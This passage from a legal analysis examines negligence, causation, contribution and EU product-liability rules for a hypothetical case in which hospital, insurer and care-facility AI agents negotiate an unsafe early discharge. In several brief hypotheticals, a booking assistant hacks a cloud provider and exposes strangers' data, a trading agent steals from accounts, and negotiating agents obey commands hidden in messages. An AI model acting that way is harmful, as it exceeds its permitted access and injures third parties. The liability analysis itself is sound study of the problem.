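Tort law deals with civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and negligence is the tort that best fits the discharge case. Its elements are much the same across common law countries, according to IMDA. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused damage that is not too remote. The patient has three possible defendants, and causation determines which are worth suing.

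### The but-for test

Courts in England, Singapore and the US normally begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the basic version of the discharge case, all three owners count as causes under this test. The patient would have been safe if the hospital had insisted on day 7, or if the insurer had paid for a night nurse, which the facility could have supplied. If the facility had refused to admit anyone without night cover, the patient would presumably have stayed in hospital.

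None of the owners can avoid liability by pointing out that the harm would not have happened unless the other two had also failed. In *Environment Agency v Ellis*, a 2008 decision of the English Court of Appeal, Lord Justice May called it commonplace that a passenger hurt by two careless drivers can claim the full loss from either.

In the variant, the facility had no night nurse available, and the test gives a stranger result.

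| Change to the variant | Night nurse on duty? | Does the patient fall? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| The insurer agrees to pay | No | Yes |
| The facility has a nurse available | No | Yes |
| Both of these | Yes | No |
| The hospital waits until day 7 | No | No |

The insurer can correctly argue that its money would have bought nothing, and the facility can correctly argue that nobody would have paid for its nurse. Under the but-for test, then, neither of them caused the uncovered night, which leaves only the hospital.

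The patient can avoid part of this problem by carefully choosing which conduct to complain about. The facility's shortage made no difference, but its decision to admit the patient despite the shortage did. This approach is harder to use against the insurer. Its pressure for an early date probably brought the discharge forward, but the test applies to the careless part of a defendant's conduct, and asking for an early date is not careless in itself.

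Bargaining also makes it harder to know what would have happened if an owner had acted differently. If the insurer had authorised its agent to pay for a nurse, the hospital's agent might have traded the nurse away for something else. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of recent English guidance, mentions simulations with different inputs or safeguards as one way to fill such gaps. Experts could rerun the negotiation 200 times with the more generous mandate. If the patient got a nurse or a later date in 150 of those runs, that would be strong evidence in a civil court, where the standard of proof is "more likely than not". But the experts would need all three agents as they were at the time.

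### When two failures were each enough

Lawyers have long known that the but-for test gives the wrong answer when a harm had more causes than it needed. In the textbook example, two people carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed. Under the test, neither person caused the loss, because the other's fire would have burned the house down anyway, and almost nobody accepts that result.

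The NESS test, which the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, avoids this. An act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The discharge on day 5, the patient's unsteadiness, the insurer's refusal to pay and ordinary background facts were together enough to produce a fall with no nurse there to prevent it. This set does not include the facility's shortage, which would also have left the night uncovered. Without the refusal, the remaining conditions in the set would not guarantee an uncovered night, so the refusal is a cause. Replacing the refusal with the shortage gives a second sufficient set, so the shortage is a cause too. The hospital's early discharge is also a cause, because it is necessary to both sets.

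Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a companion to the US summary of agency law, gives the same result more directly. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. The insurer's refusal and the nurse shortage would each have been a but-for cause without the other, so both count. The official commentary applies this rule even when one of the causes was innocent, so the insurer's refusal would still count as a factual cause if the facility was not at fault for the shortage.

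Failures to act are harder to analyze than fires. Suppose a rental company hires out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hits someone without touching the pedal. Neither pressing the pedal nor repairing the brakes would have prevented the accident on its own. Wright argued that only the driver's failure to brake was a cause, because the defective brakes were never used. A court that reasoned this way about the discharge case might ask which obstacle came first. The nurse shortage would not count as a cause if the insurer's agent refused to pay before anyone asked about staff, and the refusal would not count if the facility's agent had already reported that it had no nurse.

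The order of messages would be a poor basis for liability between AI agents, because it can depend on whose server was faster that day, which has nothing to do with who was careless. A court could reasonably treat the two failures as operating at the same time, since both lasted through the night of the fall, and Section 27 would then avoid this problem.

### Two waste plants and one river

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on 7 July 2026 about unintended harm caused by AI under the private law of England and Wales. Its main conclusion, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that existing law can generally handle such harm without a special regime for AI. The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on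 cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

The final version added a discussion of material contribution, a rule that can make a wrongdoer liable for adding substantially to a harm even if the but-for test fails. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of two waste plants, one run entirely by people and the other using an AI system. The plants carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold.

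Whether the example needs a special rule depends on the amounts. Suppose the river becomes dangerous at 100 units. If each plant discharges 50, both discharges are necessary, so both plants are causes under the but-for test. If each discharges 120, either discharge would have been enough, so each plant can argue that the river would have become dangerous anyway. The material contribution rule prevents both plants from escaping liability on that argument.

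Summaries of the rule differ in a way that matters for the discharge case. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes it as covering contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient. Two equal discharges cannot fit this description, because each is sufficient if it crosses the threshold alone and necessary if it does not. The description requires at least three plants discharging 50 units each, where any two would cross the threshold. *The law of causation* recounts a larger example that senior English judges took from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough, so no single push was necessary or sufficient.

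Mandagere's (2026) version of the condition, in *You could be liable for not using AI*, requires several wrongdoers and damage that would not have occurred without their collective action. The variant meets this condition if the insurer was careless in refusing to pay and the facility was careless in having no nurse, because a nurse would have been on duty if neither had failed.

But suppose the facility's only night nurse fell ill that afternoon. Of the two, only the insurer did anything wrong, but no nurse would have been on duty that night even if it had paid. As Mandagere describes the law, an English court could find the insurer not liable, while a US court that followed section 27 would still treat the insurer's refusal as a cause.

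English courts also limit the material contribution rule. It comes mainly from industrial disease cases in which a worker inhaled harmful dust from several sources. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings*, the Court of Appeal extended it to "indivisible" injuries, which can't be split between causes, such as a broken hip. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) explains that a contributor to such an injury can be liable for all of it. In 2025, however, the same court dismissed an appeal over the suicide of a psychiatric in-patient. LexisNexis reports that the court confirmed the but-for test as the primary approach and gave material contribution only a narrow role.

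The waste plants also differ from negotiating agents because neither plant responds to the other. Each would have discharged the same amount if the other had not existed, whereas the hospital's agent gave up day 7 in response to the other agents' offers. On systems of several agents, A&O Shearman report only the UKJT's general warning that they can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways. Courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous AI liable without developing the law further.

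An owner might argue in its defence that an agent's choice in this interaction broke the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain. Mandagere reports that the UKJT compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose limited independence does not usually break it. The hospital would therefore have trouble arguing that its own agent's concession did so. It could argue this more plausibly about the insurer's refusal, but it had sent its agent to bargain over exactly such matters and could expect the insurer's agent to refuse some requests.

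### When nobody knows whose act did the harm

Some well-known cases with several defendants concern a different problem. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Only one of them had fired it, but nobody could tell which. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his, a rule known as alternative liability.

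In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Scientists could not identify which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

In the discharge case, every owner's part is known, so the patient doesn't need either exception. But suppose the hospital's agent and the facility's agent had each carelessly sent an outdated report that the patient could walk unaided, and the insurer's agent had relied on only one of them. If nobody could establish which one, a US court might apply *Summers* and require the hospital and the facility each to prove that its report wasn't the one used.

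An English court would be less likely to apply *Fairchild*. The UKJT suggests that AI's opacity might lead courts to approach causation in a similar way, but a missing message log is a gap in the evidence, not a limit of scientific knowledge. Mandagere describes a milder remedy for such gaps, called "claimant benevolence". If a defendant failed to record something it should have, the court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

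Courts also maintain the distinction between contributing to a harm and contributing to a risk. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes care-home Covid claims that failed because the claimants could not link the infections to anyone's wrongdoing. The judge feared that accepting an increased risk as proof of contribution would extend the *Fairchild* exception to disease claims in general. In the invented discharge case, it is a given that a night nurse would have kept the patient safe, but a real patient would have to prove that a nurse would probably have prevented the fall. Evidence that falls are somewhat rarer on staffed wards might not be enough.

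### Does a deal make the owners partners in a wrong?

People who act in concert can be liable for a wrong that only one of them physically commits. If one driver in an illegal street race hits a pedestrian, the other is liable too, because both joined in a dangerous plan. The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers people who pursue a common design and people who knowingly give substantial help to another's wrong. English law requires a common design, and in 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that an accessory must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful.

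The three owners' agents made an express agreement that included both the early date and the absence of a nurse, so the owners at first seem to fit this description better than most defendants do. But parties who bargain with each other usually have separate aims, and a contract to move a patient is lawful. The owners also differ from racing drivers, who each know that there is a race, because no person at the hospital, the insurer or the facility knew that the deal combined the two terms.

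A patient's lawyer could reply that the agents processed both terms and that the owners should be responsible for what their agents processed. That argument would extend a rule about knowing participation to almost every automated contract. A court that followed the majority in *Quoine* would look instead at what the people who set up the software had in mind. The answer would change if the owners had agreed beforehand that patients discharged early would have no night nurse, knowing that some would fall.

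### Was the fall foreseeable?

An owner can be a cause of the fall and still not be liable in negligence if it took reasonable care. Much of this depends on what the owner could foresee, and IMDA's working group distinguished several questions about foreseeability. A duty of care depends on whether the defendant could foresee a risk of harm to someone like the claimant. Whether the loss is too remote depends on whether the defendant could foresee that type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The law generally does not require the defendant to foresee how the harm would come about.

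The group pointed to *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which a Singapore court has followed. Workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion. Nobody expected the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. IMDA compares this to a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss.

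On this approach, the owners in the discharge case can't rely on the novelty of how their agents reached the deal. A fall at night is a predictable injury for a patient who leaves hospital early, and the agents' trade of the discharge date against a nurse affects only how that injury came about.

The type of harm is not always easy to separate from the manner in which it occurs. IMDA also discussed a hypothetical personal assistant whose user tells it to sign up for a popular class. When it cannot open a file with her details, it hacks the cloud provider that stores the file. This exposes strangers' data, and some of them become victims of identity theft. The harm is foreseeable if described as financial loss, but much less so if described as the result of a booking assistant hacking a cloud provider. The group thought one could argue that the hacking was abnormal and out of proportion to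 the task.

Some members replied that everyone now knows AI agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one might have foreseen and accepted that risk, especially since the degree of autonomy is a choice. This goes too far if it means every surprise was foreseeable, because foreseeability would then no longer limit liability. The group recognised that the problem would remain unless the type of harm was defined. The reply is more convincing as an argument about care, because an owner that knows its agent may act unpredictably has a reason to restrict what the agent can do alone.

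How the harm happened can still matter to whether a defendant was careless, because a precaution has to address a particular way things can go wrong. According to Mandagere, the UKJT accepts that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted how the software would fail. This does not contradict the Singapore group's point, which was about remoteness.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that autonomy hides the human choices behind an AI system's actions, and that systems with several agents turn a gap in responsibility into a "chasm". In their example, an agent receives a lawful request for a market report and creates other agents to copy protected material on a large scale. This concern fits agents that invent their own methods, but in the discharge case every concession used a permission that an owner had given, so a court can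 examine the permissions directly.

### What care an owner should take with strangers

Reasonable care matters only if the owner owed a duty. The hospital owes one to its patient, and the facility owes one at least from admission. It is less certain that the insurer owes one. A California court considered a similar dispute in *Wickline v State* (1986). A doctor had asked a public insurance programme for eight more days in hospital, the programme approved four, and the patient later lost a leg. The court held that the programme was not liable, because the doctors had decided to discharge the patient and had not protested. But it added that those who pay for care can be accountable when flaws in their cost controls lead to medically inappropriate decisions.

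In the discharge case, no doctor was involved between the insurer's refusal and the patient's departure. This makes the insurer easier to blame than the programme in *Wickline*, although the insurer would say the hospital was still responsible for judging whether the patient was fit to leave.

IMDA's group began its analysis of the standard of care with what each party controls. A company that deploys an agent chooses its task, its limits and when it must ask for help. The UKJT's list for professionals, as A&O Shearman summarise it, includes checking that an AI system suits the task, understanding it, testing it and overseeing its outputs. The UKJT considers a failure of oversight likely to be negligent. On that view, the hospital starts from a weak position because it let a clinical decision take effect without anyone reading it.

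There is little established practice for agents that bargain with outsiders, but an owner is not entitled to assume that the other agents will behave well. English courts take the same approach to driving. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), the House of Lords said that drivers need not expect every kind of folly but must allow for the common ones. Experiments have shown some common follies of negotiating agents, such as revealing their owners' limits, accepting the first offer or obeying commands hidden in a message. An owner that tested its agent only against cooperative software would have ignored these findings.

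The precaution that would have prevented the fall was simpler, because any of the owners could have made its agent stop when an early discharge came without night cover. The chemical manufacturer in the earlier example might never have learned which route the carrier chose, but here the final agreement showed both the discharge date and the lack of a night nurse. Each owner checked whether its own terms were within its limits, but none checked whether the whole deal was safe.

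US courts sometimes weigh such precautions with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if its burden (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose one in 500 transfers of this kind ends in a fall that costs €300,000, an expected loss of €600 per transfer. Having a nurse review each transfer might take ten minutes and cost €10. Even if the review prevented only half the falls, it would save an average of €300 per transfer, less the cost of any extra care the nurse ordered. These figures are invented, but they would have to be far off to make the review unreasonable.

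This calculation assumes that someone had thought of the dangerous combination. The hospital and the facility would struggle to deny that they had, since planning a discharge ordinarily involves asking who will look after the patient at night. The insurer could argue that it assesses costs and relies on clinicians to reject an unsafe plan. That argument is weaker if the insurer knew that the other two owners had also left the decision to software.

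If a court found that all three had taken reasonable care, the negligence claim would fail and the patient would normally bear the loss. But the hospital might still be liable in English law, because hospitals owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, which makes them liable when they entrust part of the treatment to someone else who fails. The UKJT gives the example of an NHS hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool and cannot blame the developer for a defect. Mishcon de Reya report that such a duty can make an organisation liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in deciding to use the system. The patient would have to show that arranging a safe discharge was part of the treatment the hospital had undertaken to provide. The hospital could reply that its agent had no defect and had done what its mandate allowed, but that would raise questions about the mandate itself.

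## Who must pay the injured person, and how is the bill divided?

If a court finds all three owners in the discharge case liable for the fall, it must also decide how much of the €300,000 each one owes. Suppose it assigns 50% of the responsibility to the hospital, 30% to the insurer and 20% to the facility. The court could not derive these shares from causation alone, because in the basic version of the case the fall would not have happened without each owner's conduct. The shares would mostly reflect how careless the court thought each owner had been.

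Under several liability, each owner owes the patient only its own share, which is €150,000 for the hospital, €90,000 for the insurer and €60,000 for the facility. Under joint and several liability, each owes the full €300,000, although the patient can't collect more than that in total. The patient could sue the hospital alone, which would then bring a contribution claim to recover €90,000 from the insurer and €60,000 from the facility.

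If every owner can pay, both rules lead to the same final bill, apart from the cost of the second claim. The rules differ when one owner can't pay. Suppose the facility is insolvent and has no insurance that covers the fall. Under several liability, the patient receives €240,000 and loses the remaining €60,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient still receives €300,000, and the hospital and the insurer must cover the facility's share. If they split it in the ratio of their own shares, 50 to 30, the hospital pays another €37,500, for a total of €187,500, and the insurer pays another €22,500, for a total of €112,500.

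Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* gives the usual justification for the joint rule, that overcharging a defendant who was slightly at fault is less unfair than leaving an innocent person unpaid. In the discharge case, the hospital and the insurer also chose to deal with the facility and could have checked its finances, while the patient had no part in the negotiation. But the rule can be harsh. If the hospital were insolvent too, the insurer would owe €300,000 although it was only 30% responsible.

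### Contribution under English law

When several wrongdoers cause an injury that can't be divided between them, English law generally makes each liable for all of it. The UK's *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* then lets anyone liable for the damage recover a contribution from others liable for "the same damage", whether in tort, contract or otherwise. The court orders whatever amount is "just and equitable", considering how far each party was responsible. It can excuse a party from contributing or make that party repay everything.

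Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* summarises *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK*, a Court of Appeal decision on how judges should use this discretion. They should give most weight to responsibility for the damage itself and only limited weight to factors that did not help cause it. For example, if the insurer deleted its agent's messages after the fall, that would be blameworthy but should not raise its share by much.

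The Act has no special rule for insolvency, but the court's discretion seems wide enough to allow the 50 to 30 split. Zavos, writing about California, argued for dividing an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else in proportion to fault, including an injured person who was partly to blame. Suppose the patient had ignored an instruction to ring for help, and the court held the patient 20% responsible, the hospital 40%, and the insurer and the insolvent facility 20% each. The facility's unpaid €60,000 would then be divided among the hospital, the insurer and the patient in the ratio 40 to 20 to 20. The patient would bear €15,000 of it and receive €225,000, compared with €180,000 under several liability and €240,000 if the hospital and the insurer had to pay the whole shortfall.

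A contribution claim works only against someone who is liable to the injured person. In the discharge case, the insurer may not owe the patient a duty of care. If it doesn't, the hospital can't use the Act to recover anything from the insurer, even though the insurer's refusal to pay for a nurse helped cause the fall. With the facility insolvent, the hospital would then pay €300,000 instead of €187,500.

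The hospital could protect itself by contract, because the Act preserves agreed rights to an indemnity and lets parties set their own rules on contribution. An insurer that had promised to cover part of any loss from early discharges would owe that money even if it had not wronged the patient.

The owners must also be liable for the same damage. Keoghs' *Share and share alike* describes a dispute over a hospital building in which an architect sought contribution from the contractor. The claim failed because the contractor was liable for late delivery, while the architect's breach had weakened the hospital's contractual position against the contractor. The patient's injury is the same damage for all three owners. But if the insurer were liable only for wrongly refusing to pay for a night nurse, the hospital might be unable to make it share the cost of the injury.

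A legal limit on what one owner owes the patient also limits what the other owners can recover from that owner in contribution. If a statute capped the facility's liability at €40,000, the hospital could recover no more than that from a solvent facility, even though the facility's share was €60,000. Under the Act, a hospital that settles in good faith can claim contribution without proving that it was liable, as long as the facts alleged against it would have made it liable. This is useful when the owners disagree about what their agents did and want to avoid a trial.

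If the facility is insolvent, its insurance may still pay the injured person. In England, a 2010 statute lets an injured person claim directly against an insolvent wrongdoer's insurer, but only if the policy covers the loss. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns of "silent AI", meaning policies that do not clearly include or exclude losses from decisions made with AI.

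### The rules in US states

US states differ on who bears the missing share. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with a mixture. Kennedys count fifteen jurisdictions with pure joint and several liability, so the totals depend on how one classifies the exceptions.

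The American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026) describes several of the mixtures. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as lost earnings and the cost of care, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as pain. If €200,000 of the patient's loss were economic and €100,000 non-economic, the patient would lose €20,000 if the facility were insolvent.

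| Rule, with the facility insolvent | Patient receives | Hospital pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, as in Florida | €240,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 |
| Joint for economic losses only, as in California | €280,000 | €175,000 | €105,000 |
| Joint and several, with contribution | €300,000 | €187,500 | €112,500 |
| Joint and several, without contribution, if the patient collects only from the hospital | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |

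The middle two rows assume that the hospital and the insurer divide the facility's share 50 to 30. The last row follows Alabama's general rule, which bars contribution between wrongdoers. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer list exceptions for parties with a valid indemnity agreement, for parties liable without fault because of a duty they could not delegate, and for some medical malpractice cases.

Other states use a threshold. In Iowa, a defendant with at least 50% of the fault is jointly liable for economic losses, and one with less is liable only for its own share. If the hospital had exactly 50% of the fault, it would have to cover the facility's part of the economic loss, and the patient would receive €280,000. At 49%, the patient would receive €240,000. One percentage point is a weak basis for a €40,000 difference, because a court has no precise way to measure fault in a negotiation between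 three agents.

The type of claim can also matter. The American Medical Association notes that Illinois always applies joint and several liability to negligent parties in medical malpractice cases. Connecticut starts with several liability, but if a defendant's share cannot be collected within a year of the judgment, the court redistributes the non-economic part among the other defendants. None of them has to cover more than its own percentage of the uncollected amount, so the patient may still bear some of the loss.

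### Duties that a hospital cannot hand over

All these rules divide a loss among parties that are already liable, but a non-delegable duty can make another party liable even if it was careful itself. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin trace the modern English rule to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which concerned a pupil badly injured in a swimming lesson that her school had outsourced. An organisation that owes such a duty is liable for a contractor's carelessness only if the contractor was performing an integral part of the organisation's own functions.

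The UKJT's example of an NHS trust with a defective diagnostic tool meets this condition because, as Mandagere explains, diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. The trust would have to compensate the patient and then, according to A&O Shearman, seek contribution from the tool's developer.

A non-delegable duty differs from vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. Software can't commit a legal wrong, so the trust isn't vicariously liable for the tool. It would be vicariously liable for a radiologist who used the tool carelessly.

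In the discharge case, the hospital's duty could cover the facility's conduct as well as its own agent's. If the hospital had undertaken to provide rehabilitation as a stage of treatment, it might be liable for the facility's carelessness in admitting the patient without night cover. If the facility took over as an independent provider, the patient would have to claim from the facility for that carelessness. A hospital that was liable but had done nothing wrong itself could ask the facility for a complete indemnity, but if the facility was insolvent, the hospital would bear the loss instead of the patient.

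### Claims against the makers in England and the US

The companies that built the agents may have more money than the facility, but in England a developer owes contribution only if it is liable to the patient. According to the UKJT, the maker of a specialised tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The UKJT considers the maker of a general-purpose model unlikely to owe such a duty for uses it could not foresee.

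Pinsent Masons report the panel's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. That would help the patient, because no clinician read the deal between the agents. But a developer could reply that it made a tool for negotiating within limits, and that the hospital chose those limits and decided nobody needed to approve the result.

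Strict liability would avoid the argument about care, but English law applies it mainly to physical products. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co conclude that it might apply to radiology equipment with built-in AI but probably not to a chatbot used by a clinician, and the agents in the discharge case are closer to the chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing this gap. In July 2026, Clyde & Co expected a public consultation later that year and thought any change might take some time after that.

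The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. The injured person would then have to prove that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its agent.

US product law also has a rule for harm caused by combining parts from different companies. Under the component-parts doctrine, a company that sells a sound valve is normally not liable if another company builds it into an unsuitable machine, unless the seller was substantially involved in that work. The assembler is responsible for the machine because it chose the parts and could check how they worked together.

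Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes fixed parts chosen in advance, whereas a coordinating agent can pick specialist agents while it works. A court would have to decide whether the coordinating agent's developer is the assembler despite never specifying the parts. An assembler is even harder to identify in a negotiation. The hospital's agent might have chosen this facility from several with a free bed, but it did not build the facility's agent into a product. Each maker could say it supplied a sound part, and no company would be responsible for the whole.

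### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. The new directive defines software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive, and that a correction changed it. An agent that a hospital started using in November 2026 would remain under the 1985 directive.

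EU countries had to write these rules into national law by the same date. By mid-2026 they were at "markedly different stages", according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, which listed Hungary as finished after it adopted its law in December 2025. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported on 1 December that Germany's new law would cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. If a country is late, an injured patient there normally can't invoke the directive directly against a private company, because a directive binds states.

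The manufacturer can be a company that developed the agent, even for its own use, or one that sells it under its own brand. A hospital that built its own agent might therefore be liable as a manufacturer, although a public hospital could argue that it was not using the agent in a commercial activity. The directive normally does not cover a hospital that bought its agent, so the patient would have to sue it under national law.

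An owner who buys an agent also becomes a manufacturer if they substantially modify it without the original manufacturer's involvement and then put it into service. Setting ordinary limits for a discharge agent would hardly count as a substantial modification, because its maker expected owners to do that. But adapting an agent designed to buy office supplies so that it could negotiate discharges might change its purpose and create a new hazard.

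The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally, and only when natural persons suffer the damage. An injured person can also recover the resulting financial losses, so the patient can claim care costs and lost earnings. Compensation for pain depends on national law.

The directive does not cover money lost without any such damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new protection for injuries with JPMorgan Chase's October warning that customers who gave an AI agent their login details would bear any losses. The directive would not cover those losses, or a costly sponsorship like the one Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to.

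### Three agents that worked as designed

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent can therefore work exactly as its designers intended and still be defective, just as a heater can be defective if its normal temperature burns anyone who touches it. The court considers all the circumstances, including how other products used with the product, such as those connected to it, can foreseeably affect it.

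This factor seems to fit the discharge case. The hospital's agent gave up day 7 because of messages from two other agents, and a company that sells negotiating software can hardly call such messages unforeseeable. A manufacturer might object that an agent representing the other side is not "used together with" its product in the way that a phone is used with a smart lock. It might also object that the hospital's mandate caused the danger, because the hospital could have made an early discharge conditional on night cover.

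The first objection is weak, because the agent can't do its job without another side to negotiate with. The second depends on what the company sold. If it marketed the software for planning discharges, patients could reasonably expect the software to refuse an early discharge without night cover, or at least to ask a nurse. If it sold a general negotiating tool and clearly told owners to build in their own medical checks, the hospital would look more responsible than the company.

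The facility's agent might be defective for a similar reason, since it admitted a patient without safe night cover. The insurer's agent is harder to fault if its purpose was to assess costs and it left clinical safety to others. None of the makers could easily use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was on sale or under the maker's control. Hospitals already know that patients fall at night, and experiments have shown that negotiating agents concede points and accept poor deals.

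But the directive assesses products individually. Nobody placed the three agents on the market as one system, so the patient can claim only if at least one of them was itself defective. If the court found that each agent had all the safeguards people could expect of it, no manufacturer would be liable, even though the agents had together arranged an unsafe discharge. A later update that made an agent check for night cover would not be enough to prove the earlier version defective, because a product is not defective merely because a better version appears.

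The rule on components may offer a way around this. The directive defines a component broadly enough to include an item connected to a product, and a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to connect. The rule clearly helps when a company builds its agent on another company's language model, because the model's developer can be liable as well, unless the fault lay in the agent's design or the agent maker's instructions. It would be hard to argue that the insurer's agent is a component of the hospital's, since supporting a common message format is probably not enough to make a company responsible for every agent that uses it. Even if the insurer's agent did count as a component, it would still have to be defective.

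### Proof and payment under the directive

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's directive make this easier. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

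None of the agents in the discharge case malfunctioned in an obvious way, so the patient would probably rely on another rule, which applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The court must then presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely, and the same applies to a causal link. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Faegre Drinker report that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. Participants at a discussion in Brussels in March 2026 warned that differences between countries could increase litigation.

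The disclosure rule covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the patient sues the company that made the hospital's agent, that company may have design documents and test results but no record of the negotiation. The three owners may hold that record, and the patient would then have to rely on national rules for obtaining evidence from parties outside the claim.

Article 12 makes two manufacturers jointly and severally liable if both are liable for the same damage. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the patient does not fall because someone else also contributed. If the hospital's agent was defective, its maker would owe the patient the full €300,000 even if the hospital had written a careless mandate. A contract could not reduce that amount, but a court could if the patient was partly at fault. If no liable company can pay, countries are allowed, but not required, to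 compensate injured people through a special scheme.

National law then decides who reimburses whom. In Ireland, the Oireachtas' *Civil Liability Act, 1961* (1961) sets each contribution at what is just and equitable given the contributor's degree of fault. This test is hard to apply to a manufacturer that is liable without having been careless. If the hospital was careless, a court might make it repay most of what the manufacturer had paid.

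The directive also lets a small software company protect itself through an agreement with a larger manufacturer that builds its software into a product. If the manufacturer agrees not to seek repayment from the company, the manufacturer must bear the loss when that software proves defective. The patient can still claim from both.

### The proposal that the EU withdrew

The new directive does little for a patient whose complaint is about how an owner used its agent. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order both providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw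 no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The proposal would have helped most where the patient could show that the hospital had supervised its agent badly but could not show how this had affected the negotiation. Even then, a court would have had to decide whether terms produced by three agents were the output of the hospital's system. Without the proposal, a patient suing any of the three owners in an EU country has to rely on national rules about fault and proof, unless that owner also counts as a manufacturer.

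## What must each deployer do under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is mainly a product safety law. It sets out what organisations must do before and while they use AI, while other rules cover compensation. The Act's duties apply to each AI system separately. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If each owner in the discharge case bought its agent from a different software company, there are three systems, three providers and three deployers.

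The negotiation has no provider or deployer of its own. No company developed the three agents as a set, and no owner has authority over the other two agents. An inspector can ask the hospital whether it used its agent properly, but nobody had a duty to test how the three agents would behave together.

### Which of the agents are high-risk?

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product that certain EU safety laws require an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The provider sets that purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. The draft,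 published for comment in May 2026, is not binding.

The classification of the three agents depends on details that the discharge case has so far left open. Suppose their makers sold them for these purposes:

| Owner | Purpose of its agent | Likely class | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Plans discharges, using medical device software that estimates whether a patient is fit to leave | High-risk under Article 6(1) | 2 August 2028 |
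| Statutory health insurer | Decides which care a public scheme will pay for | High-risk under Annex III, point 5(a) | 2 December 2027 |
| Rehabilitation facility | Matches patients to free beds | Probably not high-risk | Not applicable |

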